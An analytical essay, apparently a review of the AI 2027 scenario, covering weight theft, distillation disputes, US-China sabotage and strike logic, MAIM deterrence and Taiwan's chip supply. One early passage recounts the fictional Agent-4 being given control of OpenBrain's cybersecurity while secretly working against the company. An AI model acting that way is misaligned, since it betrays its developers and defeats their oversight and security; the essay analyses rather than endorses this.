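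Dean estimates that this reduces the number of Chinese spies with access to OpenBrain's most important secrets from 20 in December 2026 to three in April 2027 and one in August. He expects the total number of employees with that access to fall from 2,000 to 300 and then 200 over the same period. He starts from a rough rate of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. The last spy can still tell Beijing how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4, until American wiretaps expose the leak in August.

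Tighter security makes OpenBrain less safe from its own AI. The company puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity because the AI is an excellent hacker and the danger from China is so great, but Agent-4 is working against the company. OpenBrain has also got rid of some of the employees most likely to object.

### How well real companies protect their weights

AI companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. The estimate is close to Dean's forecast for 2026 but doesn't independently confirm it, because the AI Futures Project credits Thiergart with early ideas and feedback for *AI 2027*. The group considers it unlikely that any leading company will soon have security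 good enough to stop China.

Dean also polled participants at two AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. Seventeen thought that no company would reach SL5 without both government help and a strong incentive, such as a legal requirement. Fifteen doubted that the government could get a company there within six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion.

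These answers support the general picture, although people who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most. They give weaker support to the specific event in the story, in which China steals the best model by early 2027, because the question covered theft by any state from any frontier American developer over five years.

The experts were less sure that Washington would discover a theft. Ten people at the second workshop, in January 2025, put the chance of discovery within a month at 47%. Dean raised this slightly and assumed that discovery would take up to four weeks, whereas in the story OpenBrain notices immediately. But Dean also expects the weights to total 8 to 10 terabytes, about three times as much as in the story, which would make the transfer longer and perhaps easier to spot.

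Most of the theft's consequences follow from its early detection. If nobody had noticed the theft, the President would have had nothing to retaliate for and much less reason to send in military staff. OpenBrain might have kept its connections open, and China could have returned to steal Agent-3.

As of December 2026, no state is widely known to have stolen the weights of a frontier American model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. By the workshop's estimate, the US government could easily miss a theft for a month or more, and a company or government that found one might keep it secret.

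### Copying answers instead of weights

American companies and officials have complained publicly about distillation, a different kind of copying in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. The developer gets some of the rival model's abilities but not its weights, and still needs its own model and the chips to train it.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covered December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories, according to the American radio station WDEZ. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes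 visant à distiller Claude* (2026) put the total at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, including 151 million by Alibaba. That is about twelve times the February figure, although some of the increase may reflect better detection.

The NSA, CISA and FBI took up the complaint the same month in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The American agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They also said Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

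Some of the details are unreliable. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have mixed up earlier and later campaigns. The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development is also hard to test, because a count of exchanges measures how much material a company collected, not how much its model improved.

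Beijing rejects the accusations. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Chinese AI was the result of self-reliance and called for more cooperation (AP, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

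Anthropic and the American agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, and Anthropic notes that developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. They complain that Chinese companies broke the terms of use and got round a ban on customers in China. The ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address that complaint. The charge of a double standard is stronger, and Fortune (2026), like Ding, brought up Anthropic's settlement over pirated books. But that charge doesn't settle whether the copying took place.

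The US government was slow to punish the companies. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October it had not put them on the Entity List, which restricts American sales to listed foreign companies. Meanwhile, Anthropic introduced technical measures that make its models' reasoning harder to extract.

### Renting chips abroad

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) noted that distillation could make export controls less effective, because Chinese developers can build on American models without having as many advanced chips. They have also been able to rent computing power in data centres outside China. In November 2026 Washington also restricted that access, while OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described both moves as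 attacks on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on.

The two measures are already delaying major releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These reports suggest that both routes were valuable, but Washington and the companies acted at about the same time, so it is unclear from the delays which one mattered more. The Chinese Commerce Ministry had complained in September that Washington wanted a monopoly over computing power.

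Rented chips would be less useful to a government that had stolen weights, because it would be very unlikely to run a stolen American model in a foreign data centre that Washington could inspect or close. It would need enough chips under its own control. *AI 2027* is right to make a shortage of chips the main limit on what DeepCent can do with Agent-2.

### How copying would change the story

If China could only copy the answers of OpenBrain's models, it would depend on which models the company released. OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini in late 2026 and Agent-3-mini in July 2027, but never Agent-2. Between those releases, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from about 2 to 10, and DeepCent would have no new OpenBrain model to learn from. DeepCent would probably enter the summer at least six months behind. The argument in October that a pause would hand China the lead would then be much weaker.

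China would catch up somewhat after OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July, because even that model is better than a typical OpenBrain employee. OpenBrain could prevent this by withholding the model, but it would lose customers and investment while its American rivals are catching up with its older systems and pressing for regulation. Real companies face the same choice when they decide whether to release a model that rivals can copy. Keeping their best models private would stop rivals from distilling them, but it would also give rivals more reason to steal the weights.

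Distillation would also change the politics. China would not have to save a single attempt for the best moment, because a developer can distil every new model and open new accounts when it loses the old ones. The White House would not suddenly learn that the country's best AI was in Chinese hands. The real dispute has built up over at least seven months of accusations and denials, and Washington and the companies have responded with blocked accounts and trade rules rather than warships. A gradual dispute leaves more time for negotiation, although it could still escalate. The American agencies already advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, so that a rival who trains on them gains less.

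## Sabotage, air strikes and nuclear threats

In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and the US President responds with the first American attack, ordering hackers to sabotage DeepCent. Over the next year the two governments consider air strikes, an invasion of Taiwan and nuclear war, but none of these happens. The AI Futures Project describes the attacks and plans in some detail but explains much less about why the two sides hold back.

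### From hacking to nuclear threats

The first American cyberattacks do no serious damage, at least not immediately, because China has prepared for them. Dean expects Beijing to start worrying about American sabotage in mid-2026, when it begins to unify its AI companies, and this fear shapes the design of the CDZ. By the time of the theft, the site holds 40% of China's AI compute. It has no outside internet connection (an air gap), and its staff work in separate groups that know little about each other's work. The crisis stops once both governments have moved forces around Taiwan. The AI Futures Project gives no reason, but neither side has much cause to go further, since China has the model it wanted and the United States is still ahead.

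Hackers can get around an air gap, for instance by tampering with training data before it enters the site so that the AI learns the wrong things. In Dean's forecast, both countries at first try to keep their sabotage secret, because a bug that nobody finds can disrupt research for weeks or months. Later in 2027, relations are so bad that they care less about secrecy.

Dean measures sabotage by how far it lowers the rival's progress multiplier. He compares the two sides' hackers by their "hacking horizon". An AI with a horizon of 100 hours can do half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five people 100 hours. His figures follow the race ending:

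| Date | OpenBrain's hacking horizon | DeepCent's hacking horizon | How much US attacks slow DeepCent | How much Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 40% | 5% |

Without American sabotage, DeepCent's multiplier of 10 in August would have been about 11, and its multiplier of 200 in December would have been 333. (Dean's own worked example, a fall from 27.78 to 25, applies the 10% to OpenBrain, apparently by mistake.)

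The jump to 40% relies on Dean's poll of ten people at the January 2025 workshop. They estimated how much better American AI would have to be at hacking for the United States to gain an extra month of lead in three months, which means slowing China by about a third. They put the required hacking horizon at about 23 times as long as China's. OpenBrain's is 50 times as long in December, so 40% is a reasonable reading of the poll. But the poll is weak evidence, because only ten people answered and nobody has ever seen hackers this capable.

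In August 2027 the White House asks the Pentagon to plan "kinetic" attacks (physical ones, such as air strikes) on Chinese data centres as a last resort in case the American lead is in danger. Officials try milder measures first, tightening chip export controls at once and preparing to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over private industry, to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. OpenBrain is still pulling ahead, so nobody has a reason to order a strike. The Chinese discussions are more urgent. Some officials suggest infiltrating an American data centre to steal the weights again, and others want action against Taiwan.

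Strikes come up again in October, when the Oversight Committee considers whether to stop using Agent-4. The government could make time for a pause by sabotaging DeepCent, but the committee hears that this would probably require physical strikes. The AI Futures Project calls that option "extreme and unlikely" and doesn't discuss it further. Hacking alone would not gain enough time, according to Dean's figures. If American attacks slow DeepCent by 10%, OpenBrain gains three days a month, which is far too little for a serious investigation of Agent-4.

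In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends October training a weaker but more transparent model and loses its lead. By December the American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable, and both sides have such strong defences that *AI 2027* describes a "deadlock" in cyberwarfare, although the AI Futures Project adds in a note that American attacks, and the fear of them, still slow DeepCent by about 25%. DeepCent has to test each dataset many times in case someone has tampered with it, and to work cautiously because so much of its research depends on one site.

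OpenBrain now has five times as much compute as DeepCent, so China's leaders expect to fall behind for good. They want both sides to slow down and consider going to war if Washington refuses. Diplomats discuss several kinds of agreement, but neither government wants to look weak or trusts the other to keep its word, so they do nothing. In December there is neither a treaty nor a war, and these reasons explain only the lack of a treaty.

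By February 2028 OpenBrain has a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent 150. Hundreds of thousands of American AI agents look for ways to disrupt the CDZ, mostly from outside, by targeting the chips it receives, the few people who work there and its power supply. The sabotage and China's defences against it together slow China's progress by 40%. Beijing makes vague threats of war, possibly nuclear war. Safer-3, OpenBrain's new AI, tells the President that he can hold back, race for an overwhelming advantage or make a deal. He chooses to race. He reasons that China might not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. He has no other safeguard against the cyberattacks leading to war until the two countries agree on a treaty in July.

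The 40% is harder to believe here than in the race ending. OpenBrain's multiplier is five times DeepCent's when American sabotage becomes that effective in the race ending, but only a third higher here in February 2028. More compute would let the United States run more AI hackers, which might partly compensate for the smaller lead, but Dean tentatively expects defenders to be gaining the advantage in 2028.

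By Dean's definition, a 40% slowdown means that DeepCent's multiplier would have been 250 without the attacks, higher than OpenBrain's 200. The United States would then owe its lead to sabotage, whereas *AI 2027* attributes it to extra compute. China would also have a much better reason to treat the sabotage as an act of war.

### When a strike pays

A government that is thinking about a preventive strike has to weigh four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage if left alone, *L* the loss if it does, *s* the chance that a strike prevents this, and *C* the cost of striking, including any retaliation. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it strikes, it pays *C* for certain and still faces the original danger whenever the strike fails, so its expected loss is *C* + (1 − *s*) × *p* × *L*. The strike is the better choice only if

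*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose *p* is 0.5 and *L* is 100, so the expected loss from doing nothing is 50. A strike with a 30% chance of success is worthwhile if the losses it brings are less than 15. With a 10% chance, they must be less than 5. A government can therefore be right that it faces a disaster and still have no good reason to strike, because the attack would probably fail.

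Hardening a site lowers *s*, but a measure that works against hackers may not work against missiles. China moves its chips to the CDZ to protect them from American hackers, and by August 2027 more than half of its AI compute is at that one well-known site. This makes a cyberattack less likely to succeed but gives an air strike a better chance. The CDZ is also at a nuclear power plant, so a strike could release radioactive material. That would raise *C*, though the danger doesn't come up in the story.

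Spreading chips over many sites makes it harder to destroy them all. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying any one site, its chance of destroying every site is 35% with ten sites and 12% with twenty. Dispersal gives less protection than these figures suggest, because destroying some of the sites would still slow the rival down. Dispersal also makes theft easier. Dean thinks OpenBrain's security falls behind DeepCent's during 2027 partly because American data centres are so widely spread.

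Nuclear weapons deter strikes mainly by raising *C*. Suppose a conventional strike harms the attacker by 3 units and nuclear war would harm it by 100, as much as losing the race. With a 30% chance of success, the strike is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 12%. With a 10% chance of success, the limit falls to 2%. China's threats in February 2028 could therefore be quite vague and still deter an American strike.

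The rule also shows why the leader and the follower in a race behave differently. In August 2027 the United States is ahead, so it sees a low *p* and has little to gain from a strike. China sees a high *p* that rises every month. If American defences are also improving, a Chinese strike becomes less likely to succeed the longer China waits. Chinese leaders may then feel they have to act early or not at all, even if they know little about what OpenBrain is doing.

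This simple version omits two things. A strike on a data centre usually delays a project rather than ending it, so *s* depends on how long the rival needs to rebuild. A strike also has to be better than every alternative, not just better than doing nothing. By February 2028 American hackers are already slowing China by 40%, so missiles would add less than they would have the previous summer.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

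The best-known argument that fear of sabotage could keep the peace is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), published a month before *AI 2027*. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The AI Futures Project cites the paper at the point where China considers going to war.

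MAIM is the view that states will use force to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence, and that expecting such attacks will deter states from racing. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, describes the expected attacks as hacking or, if necessary, strikes on data centres and their energy supply.

Others had already proposed bombing data centres to enforce a treaty. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, cites a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky called for an international ban whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Under MAIM, the threats come first, in the hope that they will lead to agreements.

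Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect states to resort to sabotage. A country that alone has superintelligence might develop weapons that make everyone else's nuclear forces useless, and its rivals couldn't rely on a promise never to use them. They also think rivals could feasibly stop a country before it got that far. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company needs for the race.

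Hendrycks and Khoja compare mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish a country after it attacks, whereas under MAIM a country attacks before its rival finishes building superintelligence. They conclude that objections based on mutual assured destruction therefore don't apply to MAIM. For example, they argue that a country that couldn't tell who had sabotaged its data centre would still be discouraged by the risk of losing the project.

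The preventive-attack rule helps show how the prediction could be right and deterrence could still fail. A 30% chance of success might be enough to justify an attack that demands little of the attacker. But a state that expects such an attack can still expect 70% of what it hoped to gain from racing, and may well decide to take the risk. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues make the related objection that a state that gives up its project out of fear loses the same thing as a state whose project is destroyed, so it might as well carry on. Abecassis agrees that sabotage does too little damage to stop a determined rival.

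Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can help even if the race goes on. The racing state would have to spend more on defence and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would know what it was trying to do. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue under that much pressure. Their argument is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but a more modest claim than the word "assured" implies.

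A state can deter a rival only if it knows what the rival is building. Rehman and colleagues fear attacks based on bad intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, thinks sudden advances could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and other checks would reduce it. They are right that the race causes the problem, but threats still don't work when neither side can see what the other is doing.

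In Dean's *AI 2027* forecast, the last American spy at DeepCent loses access in May 2027, and the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain loses access in August. Satellite images still show the data centres, but not what the AIs inside are doing. Both governments lose their best sources just before OpenBrain builds Agent-4.

Several critics argue that MAIM has no clear threshold for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose using an "intelligence recursion" as the threshold, meaning AI research that AIs carry out entirely by themselves. They add that a threat can work without an exact limit. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently", but no country has shut down the American power grid.

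The power grid is an easier case because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company hands over its research to AI gradually. In June 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's research would still slow by half without its human staff, so by the proposed definition it hasn't crossed the line, although its AIs already do most of the work. A Chinese official would have to judge from outside the company when the remaining humans no longer made a difference to the research.

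Abecassis warns that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no one time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think months or years are more likely, and that states could agree on earlier red lines in case this estimate is wrong. The race ending of *AI 2027* supports their estimate, since four months pass between the first AI that can do all AI research better than humans and superintelligence. That would be enough time to launch an attack already planned, but very little for a government that still had to decide whether the danger was real.

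Other critics doubt that one country could get far enough ahead for its rivals to need to stop it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that full automation could give a country an overwhelming advantage soon afterwards. But they also say that rivals would have plenty of time to act. Both claims can be true only if progress is fast enough for a lead of a few months to be decisive and slow enough for the other side to notice and attack. The timetable in *AI 2027* falls within this range, but a somewhat faster or slower one might not.

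Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the aggressor is the state trying to dominate everyone else, and that attitudes will change as governments understand what is at stake. To avoid a sudden jump to war, they want states to agree in advance on a series of escalating steps, starting with mild sabotage, and to keep discussing the limits.

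They also advise states not to harden their AI projects too much, since rivals may think they are preparing to seek dominance. This advice is hard to follow because a company that wants to stop China from stealing its weights needs many of the same defences that would protect it from sabotage. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tightens its security because of a theft, and China builds the CDZ because it fears hackers. Under MAIM, each side could easily mistake the other's precautions for a plan to dominate.

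Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also suspect that governments may not recognise the danger early enough to threaten anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. But preparing an attack is easier than deciding to use it. In *AI 2027*, AI is the White House's second-highest priority by February 2027, yet officials don't ask for strike plans until August, when OpenBrain's AI is already making research 25 times faster.

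### Why the strikes never come

The events of *AI 2027* give the United States fairly good reasons not to strike, though the text doesn't set them out. The United States is ahead until October 2027. When OpenBrain loses its lead in the slowdown ending, the President uses one of the milder measures from August and has other companies sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. After that, American leaders can expect to win without bombing anyone, and attacking a nuclear power would be a terrible risk for a somewhat faster victory.

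China's restraint is much harder to explain, especially in the race ending. In November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary knows that American AI could soon bring down his government, and his experts have convinced him that AI might also escape human control. He offers the United States "unprecedented concessions" for a pause, but the President refuses. Under the preventive-attack rule, *p* is now very high, and *L* could hardly be higher for a leader who expects to lose power. Yet the AI Futures Project describes no Chinese attack on American data centres and no discussion of one.

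China might plausibly hold back from attacking American data centres because they are far away and widely spread, which makes success unlikely, and because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might also prefer to attack Taiwan, which is closer and makes most of America's AI chips. But the authors don't give these reasons, so it's unclear whether they judged a strike on America unlikely or didn't pursue the idea. They clearly think war is possible, since some of their tabletop exercises have ended in one, and the 2026 sequel imagines an Iranian attack on a data centre.

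The danger is more explicit in the slowdown ending. China considers war and makes nuclear threats, and the President knowingly gambles that it won't carry them out. The gamble succeeds, but in reality the five months between his decision and the treaty would be very dangerous, with American hackers slowing China's most important project by 40% and both countries building robot armies.

Russia may be an even greater danger than China. It has a large nuclear arsenal and no serious AI project, so it can expect to lose whether the US or China wins. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in this position might choose preventive war if it gave up hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures" in February 2028, but the story never returns to the threat.

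## Taiwan and the supply of chips

Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* repeatedly discuss Taiwan, home to the company that makes most of America's AI chips, but never discuss bombing American data centres. A blockade or an invasion would cut off the supply of new chips but wouldn't affect those already running in the United States. How much that would matter depends mostly on how long the race lasts.

### Taiwan in *AI 2027*

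In AI 2027, China's own chips are about three years behind the best ones in mid-2026, and some party members wonder whether a blockade or full invasion of Taiwan could cancel the West's advantage. The government instead decides to gather its chips at the CDZ and steal OpenBrain's AI. In February 2027, after the theft and the American cyberattacks that follow, both countries move forces around the island to show that they are serious. The AI Futures Project suggests in a note that an arms build-up there might be the crisis that keeps AI second among the White House's priorities.

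In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan in August because the chipmaker TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. By December in the slowdown ending, China is considering war if Washington refuses a mutual slowdown and, according to an aside, was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. China doesn't invade in either ending, and the text doesn't explain why.

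### How long a cut would have to last

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total stock of chips grows at that rate too. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so another normal year would bring the total to about 50 million. If nobody could make new chips during that year, the world would still have 20 million, or 40% of what it would otherwise have had.

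More generally, a complete stop lasting *t* months leaves 2^(−*t*/9) of the expected stock. A war over Taiwan would stop only part of the supply, because some factories are elsewhere. The table shows a country's compute as a share of what it would have had without the cut, assuming that its remaining suppliers keep growing at the old rate:

| Length of the cut | All new chips stop | 80% stop | 40% stop |
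|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 months | 73% | 79% | 89% |
| 12 months | 40% | 52% | 76% |
| 24 months | 16% | 33% | 66% |

These figures would be less dramatic if sales grew more slowly. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has superintelligence four months after the hawks make their case. If China had stopped 80% of the chip supply on 1 August, the compute shortfall would have grown from nothing to 21% by December, averaging about 11%. OpenBrain's experiments depend heavily on compute. If its research had slowed in proportion to the shortfall, it would have lost about two weeks of a lead over DeepCent of at least two months. The real delay would probably have been shorter, because chips that had already left Taiwan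 would have kept arriving in data centres.

The President could also have made up the loss by giving OpenBrain other companies' chips. In the slowdown ending, this step multiplies OpenBrain's compute by 2.5, as much as a normal year of new chips would.

Mid-2026 would have been a much better time for China to act against Taiwan. Losing 80% of its new chips for eighteen months would have left the United States with 40% of its expected compute by the end of 2027. Chinese leaders in the story consider acting most seriously when it would do the least to slow OpenBrain down. They might still have used it as a threat, or invaded for reasons unrelated to AI.

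In the slowdown ending, peace depends on the chip factories. Under the treaty of July 2028, both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI, which takes several months. That schedule is just about feasible at the growth rate Epoch AI measured, because nine months of production would equal the existing stock. With only a fifth of the factories, the replacement would take almost two years.

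A slower race would make Taiwan more important. Larsen told Axios that the AI Futures Project's 2026 plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, rather than a single year on the current path. By the end of a decade, nearly all the chips in use would have been made after the deal began. A country that gave up its lead in return for a slowdown would therefore have to trust that its chip supply would last.

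### What each side would lose

China would lose chips too. In the AI Futures Project's figures for the year to mid-2026, smuggled and legally imported chips account for nearly half of the growth in Chinese compute. In the story, American companies have seven times as much compute as China in August 2027. If a war ended these imports and cut the new American supply by 80%, that ratio would fall to about five after a year and a little under four after two. China would narrow the gap considerably but not close it in any period that matters to the story.

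The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, though its writer is quite unsure of it. The writer expects fighting to destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry. Even if China captured the island, it would struggle to use what was left, because much of TSMC's advantage lies in the knowledge of its engineers, who would have little reason to cooperate. The United States would keep TSMC's Arizona plant and whatever Intel could produce, and would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling.

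Chinese factories would be hard to shut down without bombing them, so the balance in chips would depend on which country could expand production faster. China might also try to disable American plants by hacking them. The writer thinks the United States would then hack China's plants in return, and that its larger stock of chips might give it the advantage.

The length of the shortage is very uncertain. The post cites one estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that the world's production of processors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Even 20 months is far longer than the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027*. By the calculation above, a country that lost 80% of its new chips for 20 months would have 37% of its expected compute.

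China might gain more by threatening the factories than by destroying them. The post suggests that a blockade, or the capture of a few outlying islands, could lead to a settlement in which Washington loosened its export controls or gave China access to the technology of TSMC or ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. An American government that didn't yet take superintelligence seriously might consider these small concessions for peace. This seems the most plausible way for China to come out ahead in compute, and *AI 2027* doesn't consider it.

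*AI 2027* gives Taiwan's government no role. One reader of the forum post objected that the island has long-range missiles and had a secret nuclear programme until the late 1980s, so it might be able to deter an attack. Another replied that a new attempt to build nuclear weapons would make war highly probable.

### Stories in which China acts

Romeo Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, published after *AI 2027*, splits into two branches in early 2033, when AI has just automated programming. In the fast branch, an American company discovers much more efficient algorithms and has superintelligence by the end of the summer. China considers stealing the weights but takes no action against Taiwan. The blockade of Taiwan happens in the slow branch, where superintelligence is still about 18 months away by default at the time of the split.

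By early 2034 in the slow branch, China makes more AI computing power than the Western supply chain, partly because robots build and run its factories. An American company pays $2,500 for an H100-equivalent, and a Chinese one pays $500. The United States expects to lose and starts to sabotage Chinese AI companies, worrying less about being discovered. China finds out late that year, blockades Taiwan and retaliates through its spies in American companies. The blockade cuts the flow of new American chips by only 40%, because the United States has already moved much of its production home. The fighting grows into a war of drones and robots, which China wins.

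The blockade has fairly little effect in the scenario. It comes after China has overtaken the United States in chip production, and China reaches the next stage of AI research within months. A 40% cut would leave the United States with almost 90% of its expected compute after four months. Dean wrote the scenario in three days and later decided that its timetable for Chinese chipmaking was too fast, closer to his 30th percentile than his median. The scenario is also weak support for the idea that Taiwan matters more in a slow race, since Dean also supplied the compute figures for *AI 2027*.

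*An optimistic scenario for Taiwan* (2025) has China start a blockade in April 2028. Chinese warships surround the island and threaten to seize or sink any departing ship that refuses inspection. Aircraft leaving Taiwan must land on the mainland first, and China threatens to bomb the runways of any airport that lets a plane evade this rule. At first, ships and aircraft that comply are only inspected. The writer admits to having less expertise here than on other subjects, but the scenario shows how China could control the island's exports while leaving the factories intact, and later decide which chips to let through.

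*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines a war over Taiwan that has little to do with AI and joins the conflicts over Ukraine and Iran. It notes that the United States has moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf because of the war with Iran. *AI 2027* assumes that the United States can send forces to Taiwan whenever a crisis demands it, which may be too optimistic.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* complains more generally that AI forecasters treat a war over Taiwan as a response to AI, although China has wanted the island for much longer than it has cared about superintelligence. A war could come first and delay AI by years. The writer reasonably asks forecasters to say when they leave such shocks out and to estimate how likely the shocks are, but accepts that the argument is weaker for anyone confident that AI will be well on its way to superintelligence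 before 2030.

### How much America depends on Taiwan

The 80% figure in *AI 2027* is a forecast for August 2027, and it covers all of TSMC, not only its plants in Taiwan. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, so the United States would lose less than TSMC's whole share in a war. But 80% may understate that share. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* lists the companies in Epoch AI's database of chip sales as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The four American companies design their main AI processors but rely on TSMC to make them.

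TSMC plans six chip factories, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona, according to the trade publication Capacity. Packaging joins a processor to its memory, and the best AI chips need a difficult version called CoWoS. TSMC aims to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029. Until then, processors made there must be sent elsewhere for it, so the new factories would be less useful in a war in 2027 than you would expect from their output. The United States would be better prepared for a blockade of Taiwan in the 2030s.

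China's own chip production is still small. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If the United States kept a fifth of Nvidia's output, it would still get five times as much computing power as Huawei produces. Attacking Taiwan would become more attractive to China as it learned to make more and better chips, because it would lose less from a war. In Dean's story, China doesn't reach that point until the 2030s, even on a timetable he now considers too fast.

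According to Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* (2025), the House Oversight Committee explored why Taiwanese chips are "more prized than ever" at a September 2025 hearing on the future of AI.

### How likely an invasion is

People linked 2027 to a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan well before *AI 2027*. In 2021 Admiral Phil Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate that China had accelerated its plans to attack the island within six years, according to Kan's (2026) testimony to a House committee. That year is also the centenary of the Chinese army. Taiwan was raising its defence spending to 3% of GDP and holding exercises to prepare its cities for an attack in December 2025, according to Axios' *Taiwan 2027* (2025). President Trump said that he didn't expect Xi Jinping to invade.

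In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, American intelligence agencies similarly concluded that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timetable for unification, according to OODA Loop's *China Isn’t Planning to Invade Taiwan in 2027, U.S. Concludes*. Fox News reports that the 2024 and 2025 assessments made no definite judgement about China's intentions, and that China is still building the forces it would need for an invasion.

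The finding seemed to soften a Pentagon projection from the previous year that China wanted to be able to take the island by force as early as 2027. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that the public version gives little of the reasoning behind it, and that it appeared as Trump was taking a friendlier tone towards Beijing and planning a summit with Xi. An outsider can't tell how much of the change came from new intelligence.

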